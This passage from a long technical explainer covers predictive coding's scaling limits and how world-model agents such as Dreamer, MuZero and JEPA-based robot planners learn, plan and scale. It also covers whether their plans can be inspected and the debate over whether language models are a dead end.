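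The proof covers linear networks that settle completely. Innocenti and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, including a 10-layer convolutional network on ImageNet (more than a million photographs) and a small 12-block transformer (the type of network behind language models) on text by Shakespeare. The gradients of the two methods pointed in almost the same direction when the networks were much wider than deep and seemed to have settled. Each run lasted only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest models needed up to 100,000 settling steps to converge. The runs compare gradients but do not show that predictive coding can train an ImageNet classifier or a language model.

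Innocenti and colleagues describe such a demonstration as future work. As of late 2026, the largest networks that researchers have fully trained to competitive accuracy with predictive coding appear to be ResNets of about 18 layers and the 15-layer convolutional network, on datasets no larger than Tiny ImageNet. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The 128-layer networks are deeper but perform much easier tasks.

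### What is left of the difference

Large language models are usually at least ten times wider than they are deep, so the approach that looks most stable for them also reduces predictive coding to backpropagation, which removes any benefit of prospective configuration. This matters for the safety argument because a wide network that settled fully would learn nearly the same thing as one trained with backpropagation, so there would be no reason to expect it to be easier to interpret or predict.

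Innocenti and colleagues see only one regime in which predictive coding has shown a clear advantage, and that advantage does not hold as networks scale up. In networks that are deeper than they are wide and start with very small weights, predictive coding escapes the flat region near zero faster. A wider network must also be deeper to keep this advantage. But the advantage relies on the default scaling, under which outputs explode with width and activities become unstable with depth. Skip connections would steady the activities, but they would also remove the flat region, and the advantage with it.

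That verdict doesn't cover the online and continual-learning results of Song and colleagues, which came from small networks. Goemaere and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments in deep networks with ePC. They say the benefits may have been only a side effect of poor signal propagation in standard predictive coding.

The theory does not rule out other scalings under which predictive coding would be stable and still differ from backpropagation. Networks in practice also rarely settle fully. Li's were 25 times wider than deep, but after 30 settling steps their weight changes had an alignment below 0.7 with those of backpropagation, where 1 would mean the same direction. This difference is real, but it may come from stopping early. Goemaere and colleagues warn that unfinished settling is not true predictive coding either, even when the network learns reasonably well.

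### Would different hardware change the costs?

Supporters often reply that these experiments run predictive coding on unsuitable hardware. Graphics processors suit backpropagation but have to simulate settling one step at a time. Innocenti and colleagues cite an estimate that predictive coding becomes about as fast as backpropagation when the number of settling steps is close to the number of layers. The number of steps cannot go much lower, because a local signal moves only one layer per step. Updating all the weights in parallel afterwards does not remove that delay.

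In an analogue circuit, the activities could be voltages that settle by themselves. Goemaere and colleagues calculate that the signal would then spread smoothly through the layers instead of shrinking in discrete jumps. A chip could do the equivalent of millions of settling steps per second using little energy. The weak signals that stall a simulation would last only briefly before the circuit settled. If that worked, even a method that gave the same weight changes as backpropagation would be worth having, because it would use less energy.

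But Goemaere and colleagues say that no such hardware exists yet, and Innocenti and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can build it. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues for dedicated hardware and claims a speed advantage in its title. Faster gradients would remove the objection about speed, but a chip would still have to train a deep network to a useful accuracy.

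Analogue hardware would not remove the ill-conditioning, which comes from the shape of the energy. A circuit would also settle slowly in the flat directions, and it would add noise of its own. ePC cannot run directly on an analogue chip, although engineers could use it to simulate a chip design before building it. Transformers would be difficult to run on a chip with only local connections, because their attention mechanism compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. Such a chip would need a substitute for attention.

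## How does a world-model agent learn and plan?

The best-known world-model agents all learn by backpropagation rather than predictive coding, but they differ in what they predict and how they use the predictions. Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations and then practises in the simulation it has learned. MuZero predicts only what matters for the score and searches through possible moves. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a compressed description of the future, which a planner can compare with a goal.

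### A plan worked out by hand

Planning is simplest when the model is already known. Suppose an agent stands at position 0 on a line and its goal is position 2. At each step it can take action 0, 1 or 2, and in its world model the action simply adds to the position: s′ = s + a. The planner looks two steps ahead and ranks plans by a cost, which is the squared distance from the final state to the goal plus a small charge for effort:

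cost = (s₂ − 2)² + 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂²)

There are nine possible plans, and these are five of them:

| Plan | Predicted states | Distance | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 → 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (2,0) | 0 → 2 → 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0,2) | 0 → 0 → 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1,0) | 0 → 1 → 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| (0,0) | 0 → 0 → 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

The other four have costs between 1.1 and 4.8, so the planner selects (1,1). The agent executes only the first action, observes where it is and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

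If the floor is slippery and the first step moves the agent by 2 instead of 1, taking the planned second action would overshoot the goal. The agent instead replans from position 2 and selects (0,0), which has zero cost, so it stays where it is.

Replanning only helps if the agent can still recover. If the first step had taken it to position 3, the best plan would again have been (0,0), now at a cost of 1, because no action leads back. Replanning also doesn't correct the mistake in the model. Anyone who approved the plan (1,1) after checking its rollout would have approved a step that went twice as far as the model predicted.

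Practical agents also have to learn the model, usually from images, and they can't list every plan. Choosing among three actions at each of ten steps already gives 59,049 possible plans, and a robot arm can move by any amount in any direction.

### Dreamer: reconstruct, then practise

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of Dreamer. Its latent state has two parts, a running memory hₜ and a sample zₜ that adds what the current image xₜ contains:

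- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

Unlike the encoder, the dynamics predictor does not receive the image. Once its prediction ẑₜ matches the encoder's zₜ, the model can use ẑₜ instead and run forward without images. Three other networks take hₜ and zₜ as input. One reconstructs the image, another predicts the reward, and the third predicts whether the episode will continue.

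The training loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred is the negative log probability that the model gives to the real image, reward and continuation. The other two terms are both the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution q and the predictor's distribution p, which is zero when the distributions are identical. L_dyn adjusts only p, to match q. L_rep adjusts only q, to make it easier to predict, and has a tenth of L_dyn's weight because too much weight would remove useful detail. Neither term affects training once the divergence falls below about 1.44 bits. Hafner and colleagues added this floor to prevent the model from making the future trivial to predict by keeping too little information about the image in the latent state.

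Dreamer learns to act inside this model. It starts from latent states in stored experience and generates imagined 16-step rollouts. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the return, which is the total reward still to come, from each state. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 16 steps away still counts for about 95% of its value. The critic is essential because most of the return therefore lies beyond the end of the rollout. An action becomes more likely if the return that followed it was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

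Dreamer trains all of these networks together while the agent collects new experience in the real environment, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller trained entirely inside a fixed simulation. If Dreamer's actor starts to exploit a mistake in the model, its next real episodes can provide the data to correct it, but only after the agent has acted on the mistake.

When Dreamer acts, it updates its latent state and samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning" (Hafner et al.).

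### MuZero: predict the score and search

MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- representation: s⁰ = h(past observations)
- dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The dynamics function takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and returns a reward r and the next latent state. The prediction function returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each move, and a value v, the expected future reward. Training runs the model forward for five steps along a real sequence of actions and adds up the errors:

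L = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

Training moves the predicted reward toward the reward the agent received, and the predicted value toward the game's result or, in Atari, toward the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. The loss has no term for reconstructing the image or the board, so the latent state only has to capture what the model needs to predict reward, value and policy.

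To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the current latent state. Each simulation follows the tree down to its edge by repeatedly picking the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all actions) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the average value found so far after that action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability the policy gives the action, and c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. Suppose move A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.7 and 14 visits, and move B has Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and 2 visits. A scores about 0.83 and B scores 1.0, so the next simulation tries B, which has a slightly lower Q but far fewer visits. At the edge of the tree, the dynamics function adds one new state and the prediction function evaluates it. That value is then passed back up the branch to update every Q along it.

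Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero then samples a real move, with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited each option. Like the agent on the line, it executes one action from a longer plan, then observes the result and searches again.

The search also provides the policy's training target. It usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so the policy learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better policy. After enough training, the policy alone provides much of the benefit of searching. In Atari, MuZero performed well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without searching.

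### JEPA: predict the latent state itself

LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 as a way to predict the world without predicting every pixel. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to work out the position of each blade of grass. A JEPA can ignore the grass and predict the path of a moving object.

The image version, I-JEPA, hides several large blocks of a picture and predicts their latent descriptions from the rest. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses a squared distance as the loss, which in simplified form is

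L = ‖ g(f(x), m) − f̄(y) ‖²

Here f encodes the visible part x, g is the predictor, m specifies which part is missing, and f̄(y) is a separate target encoder's description of the missing part. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains why this can teach a network something useful. To predict the description of a car's wheels from its bonnet, the encoding of the bonnet has to include the fact that this is a car. Random texture doesn't help the prediction, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep it.

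A world model also needs actions as input. For a latent state zₜ and an action aₜ, the loss becomes ‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖², where F predicts the next latent state.

#### Collapse

This loss has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every input to the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector. The loss is then zero, but the vector contains no information about the input. A planner using this model would find every rollout at distance zero from every goal, and it would do nothing if its objective also penalized effort. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this failure complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the outputs vary, but only within a lower-dimensional part of the latent space.

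Dreamer has some protection against learning the same latent state for every input, because a constant state could not reconstruct different images. MuZero has some protection because a constant state could not predict different rewards. A JEPA needs some other safeguard.

The usual one is a slow-moving target encoder. Training changes f but does not adjust f̄ directly. Instead, the weights of f̄ follow those of f as a moving average, which *DT-JEPA* (2026) writes as

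θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.99, the target encoder moves 1% of the way towards the other encoder at each update. I-JEPA's developers found this moving average essential. *World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment* (Molin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it makes collapse hard to reach, but the loss still doesn't penalize collapse, because a collapsed network has a loss of zero.

Other methods change what the encoder can do or what it has to preserve. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, compare several:

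- Freezing an encoder that has already learned from other images rules out collapse during this stage, but it depends on expensive earlier training.
- Variance and covariance terms penalise latent dimensions that stop varying or that duplicate each other.
- Inverse dynamics trains another network to work out the action from two successive latent states. If all latent states were identical, that network could only make the same guess every time.

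#### The Gaussian constraint

LeJEPA instead specifies that the latent states should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points that follows the same bell curve in every direction. A collapsed encoder does not fit this shape because it produces a single point or a flat sheet. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for a fixed total spread, this shape minimises the worst-case error when the future use of the latent states is unknown.

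Checking the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions directly would be slow. Their method, SIGReg, projects a batch of latent states onto random directions and uses a standard statistical test to compare each projection with a bell curve. If every possible projection matched, the whole cloud would have the right shape. SIGReg checks only a few hundred directions at a time but draws new ones at every step. The full loss is

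L = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The single setting λ replaces the target encoder and several other heuristics.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for collapsed batches that SIGReg would accept. With 64 dimensions and 256 points per batch, they found batches confined to 48 dimensions that scored better than any real Gaussian sample. Even among batches confined to 32 dimensions, 90% passed the test. Larger batches helped, but testing more directions did not, because in a batch of this size the unevenness caused by collapse is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Das and Chaudhari built these batches to fool the test, but encoders trained with LeJEPA also had far fewer effective dimensions than total dimensions.

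Das and Chaudhari also dispute the use of an isotropic Gaussian as the target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is unrelated to its direction, but the prediction term gives ambiguous images shorter vectors, so the two terms of the loss conflict. Their replacement lets length depend on direction. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

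#### Avoiding collapse is not enough

A latent state can vary in every dimension and still omit what the task needs. Molin and colleagues give the example of an encoder that captures a robot's position but not the objects it has to handle. They trained an encoder so that the similarity of two latent states reflected how close together in time the observations were. Planning with this encoder succeeded 68% of the time on a task with cubes and 77% on a more varied scene, compared with 52% and 49% for LeWorldModel, a JEPA agent that uses SIGReg.

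Liu and colleagues trained the latent states to predict measured physical quantities as well as actions. This raised the success rate on all four of their tasks compared with inverse dynamics alone, with the largest gain from 63% to 85%. This is the more promising approach for inspecting the model, because training requires known quantities to be recoverable from it. But someone has to measure those quantities, and nothing makes the encoder keep information about a hazard that isn't among them.

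### How V-JEPA 2-AC moves a robot arm

V-JEPA 2-AC is a JEPA that controls a robot arm by planning. Assran and colleagues first trained a video encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of video, using masked prediction and a slow-moving target encoder. This stage used no action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

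The predictor's loss has two parts. The first measures the difference between its prediction for the next frame and the encoding of the real frame. The second measures the error two steps ahead when the predictor takes its own prediction as input, which trains the model to handle its own errors.

To act, the system takes a photograph of the desired result and repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
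2. Sample many candidate action sequences at random.
3. Run the predictor on each sequence to get a final latent state, and measure its distance from the latent state of the goal.
4. Keep the best sequences, sample new ones around them, and repeat this refinement several times.
5. Execute the first action of the resulting sequence, take a new image and start again.

Steps 2 to 4 are called the cross-entropy method. They serve the same purpose as the table of plans in the worked example, but use latent distance instead of (s₂ − 2)².

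In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Replanning made up for some of the model's errors. In one test, the best-scoring movement was about 5 cm when the correct movement was 10 cm, but the gripper still came within 4 cm of its goal in the reaching tasks.

People still did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied separate images of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position, and the system switched between these goals after a fixed number of steps. In a timed comparison, the planner took 16 seconds to choose each action, looking only one action ahead and using 800 samples in each of 10 rounds. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Assran and colleagues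 tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way each action will move the arm.

Distance in latent space can also mislead a planner. If a wall separates an agent from its goal, the point on the agent's side nearest the goal may be right against the wall, and every small move from there towards the door increases the distance. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder so that distance in latent space approximates the number of steps to the goal. In mazes, their best version succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 54% for a JEPA with variance and covariance terms and 4% for one with a slow-moving target encoder. The encoder learns part of the objective, so the objective is no longer fully separate from the world model.

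### What each latent state keeps

A robot might earn a reward for sorting parcels while a person walks past and a light flickers. Dreamer's decoder has to reproduce the person and the flicker because both affect the image. *MuDreamer* (2024), which describes a variant without reconstruction, notes that Dreamer's design forces all information about the observations through the latent state. MuZero can drop both the person and the flicker if neither affects the reward. A JEPA can drop the flicker if it is unpredictable and will probably keep the person, whose movement is partly predictable, but its loss doesn't guarantee either outcome.

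| | Dreamer | MuZero | JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training makes the latent state predict | images, rewards, end of episode | rewards, values, policy | other latent states |
| It can discard | details that barely affect reconstruction or reward | anything that does not affect the score or the choice of move | details that are hard to predict |
| Prediction of the next state | a probability distribution | a single state | usually a single state |
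| Choice of action | learned policy | tree search guided by a learned policy | search over action sequences, in V-JEPA 2-AC |

The latent state can limit a guardrail by discarding information the guardrail needs. If the sorting robot's latent state contains nothing about people, a planner that works only from that state cannot apply a rule about keeping away from them. MuZero's approach is the most exposed to this problem, because its model may also omit whatever the designers left out of the reward.

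Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that reconstruction uses most of a model's capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. Dreamer's results suggest that the detail is often useful. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer with either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses prevented from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

The predictions also differ in how they represent uncertainty. Dreamer can sample several possible futures. Standard JEPA predictors output only one, as *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) points out in proposing a probabilistic version. If a person is equally likely to step left or right, a model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the two latent states, which may describe neither outcome. MuZero's dynamics function also returns a single state.

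### Planning at run time or only in training

V-JEPA 2-AC and MuZero use their world models when choosing each action. Dreamer uses its model only to train a policy, then acts from that policy. Between real steps, Sutton's Dyna also trained on experience simulated by its model.

Only an agent that plans at run time has an explicit plan to inspect. In the worked example, an observer could read the plan (1,1), its predicted states, its cost and the alternatives the planner rejected, all before the agent moved. Dreamer doesn't plan at run time, so it has no such record. An observer could still run Dreamer's world model forward with the actor choosing the actions. This might give a useful forecast, but the agent wouldn't use it to choose its actions.

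MuZero's plan is harder to read than the one on the line. Its search produces a tree of up to hundreds of latent states with visit counts and values, but MuZero has no decoder to turn those states back into board positions. It checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, so deeper branches can contain illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. The policy also helps determine which branches the search explores, so a dangerous option might be missing from the tree because the policy gave it a low probability and the search never evaluated it.

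Planning at run time is slow, so designers have a reason to move away from it. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside the world model to give V-JEPA 2-AC's planner a better starting point. The planner would still produce an explicit plan, but the policy would partly determine it. At the extreme, MuZero with a single simulation has a world model but chooses its actions without using it.

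Even V-JEPA 2-AC's plans are only partly readable. The actions are easy to understand because each is a movement of the gripper, but the predicted result is a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in total. Turning that grid into a picture would require training a separate decoder.

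## Do world models keep improving with scale?

In the published comparisons, larger world models trained on more data do better. These models learn by backpropagation, so they avoid the obstacles that make deep predictive coding networks hard to scale. But "better" can mean lower prediction loss, latent states that contain more useful information, or higher task success. Researchers know most about how scale affects prediction loss and least about how it affects task success.

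### Prediction loss follows scaling laws

A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute to train it, so they can forecast a large model's loss from smaller ones. World models that predict video token by token behave in much the same way. In an early example, *GAIA-1* (2023) forecast the final loss of its driving model from models with between 0.65 million and 650 million weights, the largest of which was a tenth the size of the driving model.

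Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, studied the pattern more closely, using 8.6 years of recorded play from the video game Bleeding Edge. They turned each frame into 256 tokens and looked for the best way to divide a compute budget C between the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, and the best division was

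N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51

With ten times the compute, the best model is about three times larger and trains on about three times as much data, much as for language models. But these ratios depend on the design. With 540 tokens per frame, the best model is about four times larger and trains on only 2.3 times as much data. Pearce and colleagues tested the first rule on a model with 894 million weights, using ten times more compute than in the runs used to derive the rule. The best model size and amount of data were close to the prediction, but the loss was slightly higher than predicted, probably because they had not tuned the large run carefully.

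They also trained networks to imitate the players' actions. With the same architecture, 540 tokens per frame and 10¹⁹ training operations, the best imitation network had 11 million weights and the best world model had 110 million. Imitation gives the network feedback on about 3% of the tokens, while predicting the next frame gives it feedback on about 97%. This difference is a good reason to expect world models to make use of more capacity.

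Lower loss correlated with better generated video (about 0.8), but Pearce and colleagues leave open how well loss predicts success at tasks. The loss is also an average over everything in the frame, and they suggest that a model may learn shapes and colours first and rare interactions between objects much later. If so, a model could have a low loss and still predict accidents poorly.

### Larger encoders give better representations

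Assran and colleagues measured how much scale improved V-JEPA 2, the video encoder their robot arm uses. To score each version, they froze the encoder, trained a small network on top of it and averaged the accuracy over six classification tasks. The baseline, with 300 million weights and 2 million training videos, scored 84.2%. Using 22 million videos added 1.0 point, increasing the encoder to a billion weights added 1.5, and training almost three times as long added 0.8. Sharper and longer clips raised the score to 88.2%.

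The next table compares encoders of three sizes. For the last column, the model had to name the next action in a cooking video one second before it started. The score is the percentage of cases in which the right answer was among its five guesses, averaged over types of action.

| Encoder weights | Average classification accuracy | Action anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 86.0 | 32.7 |
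| 600 million | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| 1 billion | 87.5 | 38.0 |

Assran and colleagues describe the anticipation scores as rising linearly with model size. Three sizes are little evidence for a linear trend, and the gains shrank from 3.8 points for the first 300 million extra weights to 1.5 points for the next 400 million.

Choosing better videos helped as much as adding more of them. Filtering a large YouTube collection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. However, the filter favoured scenes similar to the training data for some of the test tasks, so part of the gain may come from that similarity.

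Changes to the training method can matter as much as size. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the slow-moving target encoder with one trained to predict pixels and then frozen. Its encoders were more accurate than V-JEPA 2's for the same training compute. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) raised the best anticipation score from 39.7 to 40.8, and a real robot's grasping success by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. It changed the loss and architecture as well as the scale, so those gains can't be credited to size alone.

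### Evidence from tasks

The clearest evidence that scale improves task success comes from Dreamer. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained the third version of Dreamer at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million weights, with otherwise identical settings. They tested the agents on Crafter, a small survival game, and on one task from a set of 3D environments called DMLab. Larger agents scored higher and needed less play to learn. More training on the experience already collected also reduced the play needed. Task scores directly measure what users want, but these results cover only two tasks and a 33-fold range of sizes.

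*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a much larger model with 2 billion weights. It learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An earlier agent that imitated 270,000 hours of video rarely got beyond making sticks.

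Size explains only part of the improvement in world models. Hafner and colleagues made a series of changes to a standard video model's loss and architecture. The changes cut a common measure of error in generated video from 306 to 57 and raised the model's speed from 0.8 to 21 frames per second.

They also tested how much of the data needs to include the player's actions. This matters because the web has plenty of video but few records of what people did with their hands or controllers. All versions trained on the full 2,541 hours of video, but some had the matching actions for only part of it. On a scale where 0% is the prediction quality with no actions and 100% is the quality with all of them, ten hours of actions gave 53% on one measure of image quality and 75% on another, and 100 hours gave 85% and 100%. A model trained with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape also reached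 76% and 80% in two very different regions, for which its training data had video but no actions.

These gains in prediction don't automatically become gains in behaviour. People playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model that Hafner and colleagues tested. But the agent trained in Dreamer 4's world model found diamonds in fewer than 1% of episodes.

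### Why good prediction can still give bad plans

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, proved a link between prediction and planning. They define regret as the gap between the best achievable chance of reaching the goal and the chance with the actions the planner selects. For a plan of T steps, expected regret satisfies

regret ≤ 2Tc√R

Here R measures how much of the environment's behaviour the model fails to capture for the action it handles worst. R differs from the training loss only by a constant. The factor c depends on how common different states are.

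Scale should help in principle, because a lower R lowers the limit on regret. But R has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit, and doubling the length of the plan doubles the limit. Regret cannot exceed 1, so with c = 1 and a ten-step plan, the theorem guarantees nothing unless R is below 0.0025. The theorem also assumes that every action has a single fixed result and that the planner finds the best plan according to its model. A larger latent state can capture more of the environment, but it also increases the error from learning on limited data.

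A world model can have a low average loss and still be useless for planning. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on PushT, a standard simulated task in which a disc pushes a large T-shaped block, and the model succeeded 98% of the time. When they trained the same design on scenes with several small objects, it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials.

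The disc seldom hit the small objects, so actions changed very little of the picture. The encoder could ignore the disc and every object with almost no increase in prediction loss, and it did. Strohm and colleagues could not recover the positions of the disc or objects from its latent states, and the planner scored every plan about the same. SIGReg made the latent states vary, but not with anything useful. Doubling the size of the objects made no difference, but making more of the scene respond to actions raised success from 0.5% to 53%.

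Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised average success on the original scenes to 35%. Most of that came from moving the disc to a target. The agent succeeded 16% of the time on the harder pushing tasks and never on the hardest. A small encoder pretrained on other images reached only 5% without the extra loss, so general visual knowledge was not enough. The failure is worrying for safety because a hazard can also be small and rarely affected by the agent's actions.

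In other cases the planner is the weak part. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) kept a trained LeWorldModel unchanged but used a new planner and a new way of reading the final state, which raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) instead makes prediction errors grow much more slowly, but the planner still has more possible actions to search as plans get longer.

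Even perfect predictions may not be enough for planning. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) measures the distance to a goal through states that occur in the data, whereas most planners measure it in a straight line through latent space. This worked almost perfectly for smooth movements but fell short on tasks that involve pushing or handling objects, even when an oracle supplied the predictions. One problem, which a larger predictor would not fix, is that the method treats every movement as reversible, although an agent that can push a block may be unable to pull it back.

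A comparison on real robots also shows that the bigger model doesn't always plan better. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion weights trained on 20 million hours of video. It never successfully picked up and placed a cup or a box, while the smaller V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% and 50% of trials, respectively, in the same laboratory. Cosmos was at a disadvantage because it took four minutes to choose an action, even with a tenth as many candidates per round as V-JEPA 2-AC.

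### LeWAM: better plans from a small model

The largest recent improvement in planning came from a model with only about 17 million weights. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained a JEPA world model and a policy together, with a shared encoder. The policy proposes action sequences, and the planner adjusts them step by step to bring the predicted final state closer to the goal. LeWorldModel's usual planner starts from random sequences instead.

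On simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects, LeWAM had a success rate of 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, the rates were 46.2% for LeWAM and 10.9% for LeWorldModel. LeWAM also produced plans about 32 times faster.

Much of LeWAM's performance comes from its policy, and less comes from explicit search. On four tasks, the policy alone succeeded 86.7% of the time, and adding planning raised the success rate. Fu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task, so the results do not show that one model can learn many tasks.

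The gains were much less visible on real robots. In 90 trials across three tasks, LeWAM succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established method that imitates human demonstrations. These trials used LeWAM's policy directly, without its planner.

### What companies are building

LeCun's company AMI has raised more than a billion dollars. He co-authored V-JEPA 2.1 and LeWorldModel, both research models from March 2026. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, launched in 2024 with $230 million. In November 2025 it released Marble, which generates 3D scenes that people can explore.

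Google DeepMind built both Dreamer 4 and Genie 3, a 2025 model that generates interactive video worlds. Hafner and colleagues could not compare the two on their Minecraft tasks because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. Marble and Genie 3 are closer to generative simulators than to agents that plan. Their success would show that people want simulated worlds, but it would not show that planning improves with scale.

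### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun argues that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. They learn mainly from text, which leaves out much of what people know about the physical world because nobody needs to write it down. They also produce one token after another, without an explicit model for comparing the results of different actions. On this view, more text and compute will not fix either problem.

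The argument has fared badly for work that people can do on a computer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, although a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method. Agents have also improved quickly at paid remote work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its language model Claude Fable 5.2.

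Language models may have learned some kind of world model internally. But as far as anyone outside the companies knows, these results did not need the separate, explicit world model that LeCun proposes. His supporters can reply that proofs and files from freelance jobs are digital, and that a computer can check a proof with little computation. Physical tasks are a fairer test of their claim.

Results from Minecraft, though only a simulation, give them some support. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images, to imitate the same human players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4, even though Gemma 3's original training had used far more data and compute. Dreamer 4 had also practised inside its world model, which partly explains the gap. But an agent that only imitated the players still did better starting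 from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3.

The results of the robot trials with LeWAM are less clear. π0.5, a robot policy built on a model of images and language, succeeded in 28.9% of trials, slightly below LeWAM. It was the best at stacking rolls of tape, with 9 successes in 30 attempts compared with LeWAM's 6. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance. Diffusion Policy, which uses neither a language model nor a world model, had the highest average success rate but never stacked the tape.

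Designers can also combine the two approaches. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and set records on several video question-answering tests for models of about 8 billion weights. Strohm and colleagues instead gave a world model a small network that turns a written instruction into a goal for the planner. With written instructions, the agent reached the right place in 84% of navigation trials, compared with 100% when it had a picture of the goal. On a pushing task, it succeeded about a fifth as often with a single sentence as with a picture.

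## Do these systems learn from less data?

Some world-model agents learn from very little experience, but much of this efficiency comes from knowledge they already had. Sample efficiency is how well a system performs for a given amount of experience. Researchers usually measure it by comparing scores after a fixed number of steps, or by counting the steps each agent needs to reach a fixed score. These measures can rank agents differently, because an agent that learns fast and then stops improving compares well when the number of steps is small but badly when it is large.

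A step count also leaves out what the learner knew beforehand. Someone who tries a new video game has already spent years watching things fall, roll and collide. A developer who programs in the assumption that the world consists of moving objects gives an agent some of that knowledge without using any steps. A language model brings what it learned from its training text. Developers also tend to try many settings before the run they report, and the count leaves out the steps used in those trials. It usually leaves out computation too, so an agent can use fewer real steps by practising for longer in simulation.

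The source of the knowledge matters a great deal for the claim that world-model architectures themselves reduce the amount of data needed, though it may not matter to someone who just wants a robot to break fewer things while it learns.

### How AXIOM describes a game

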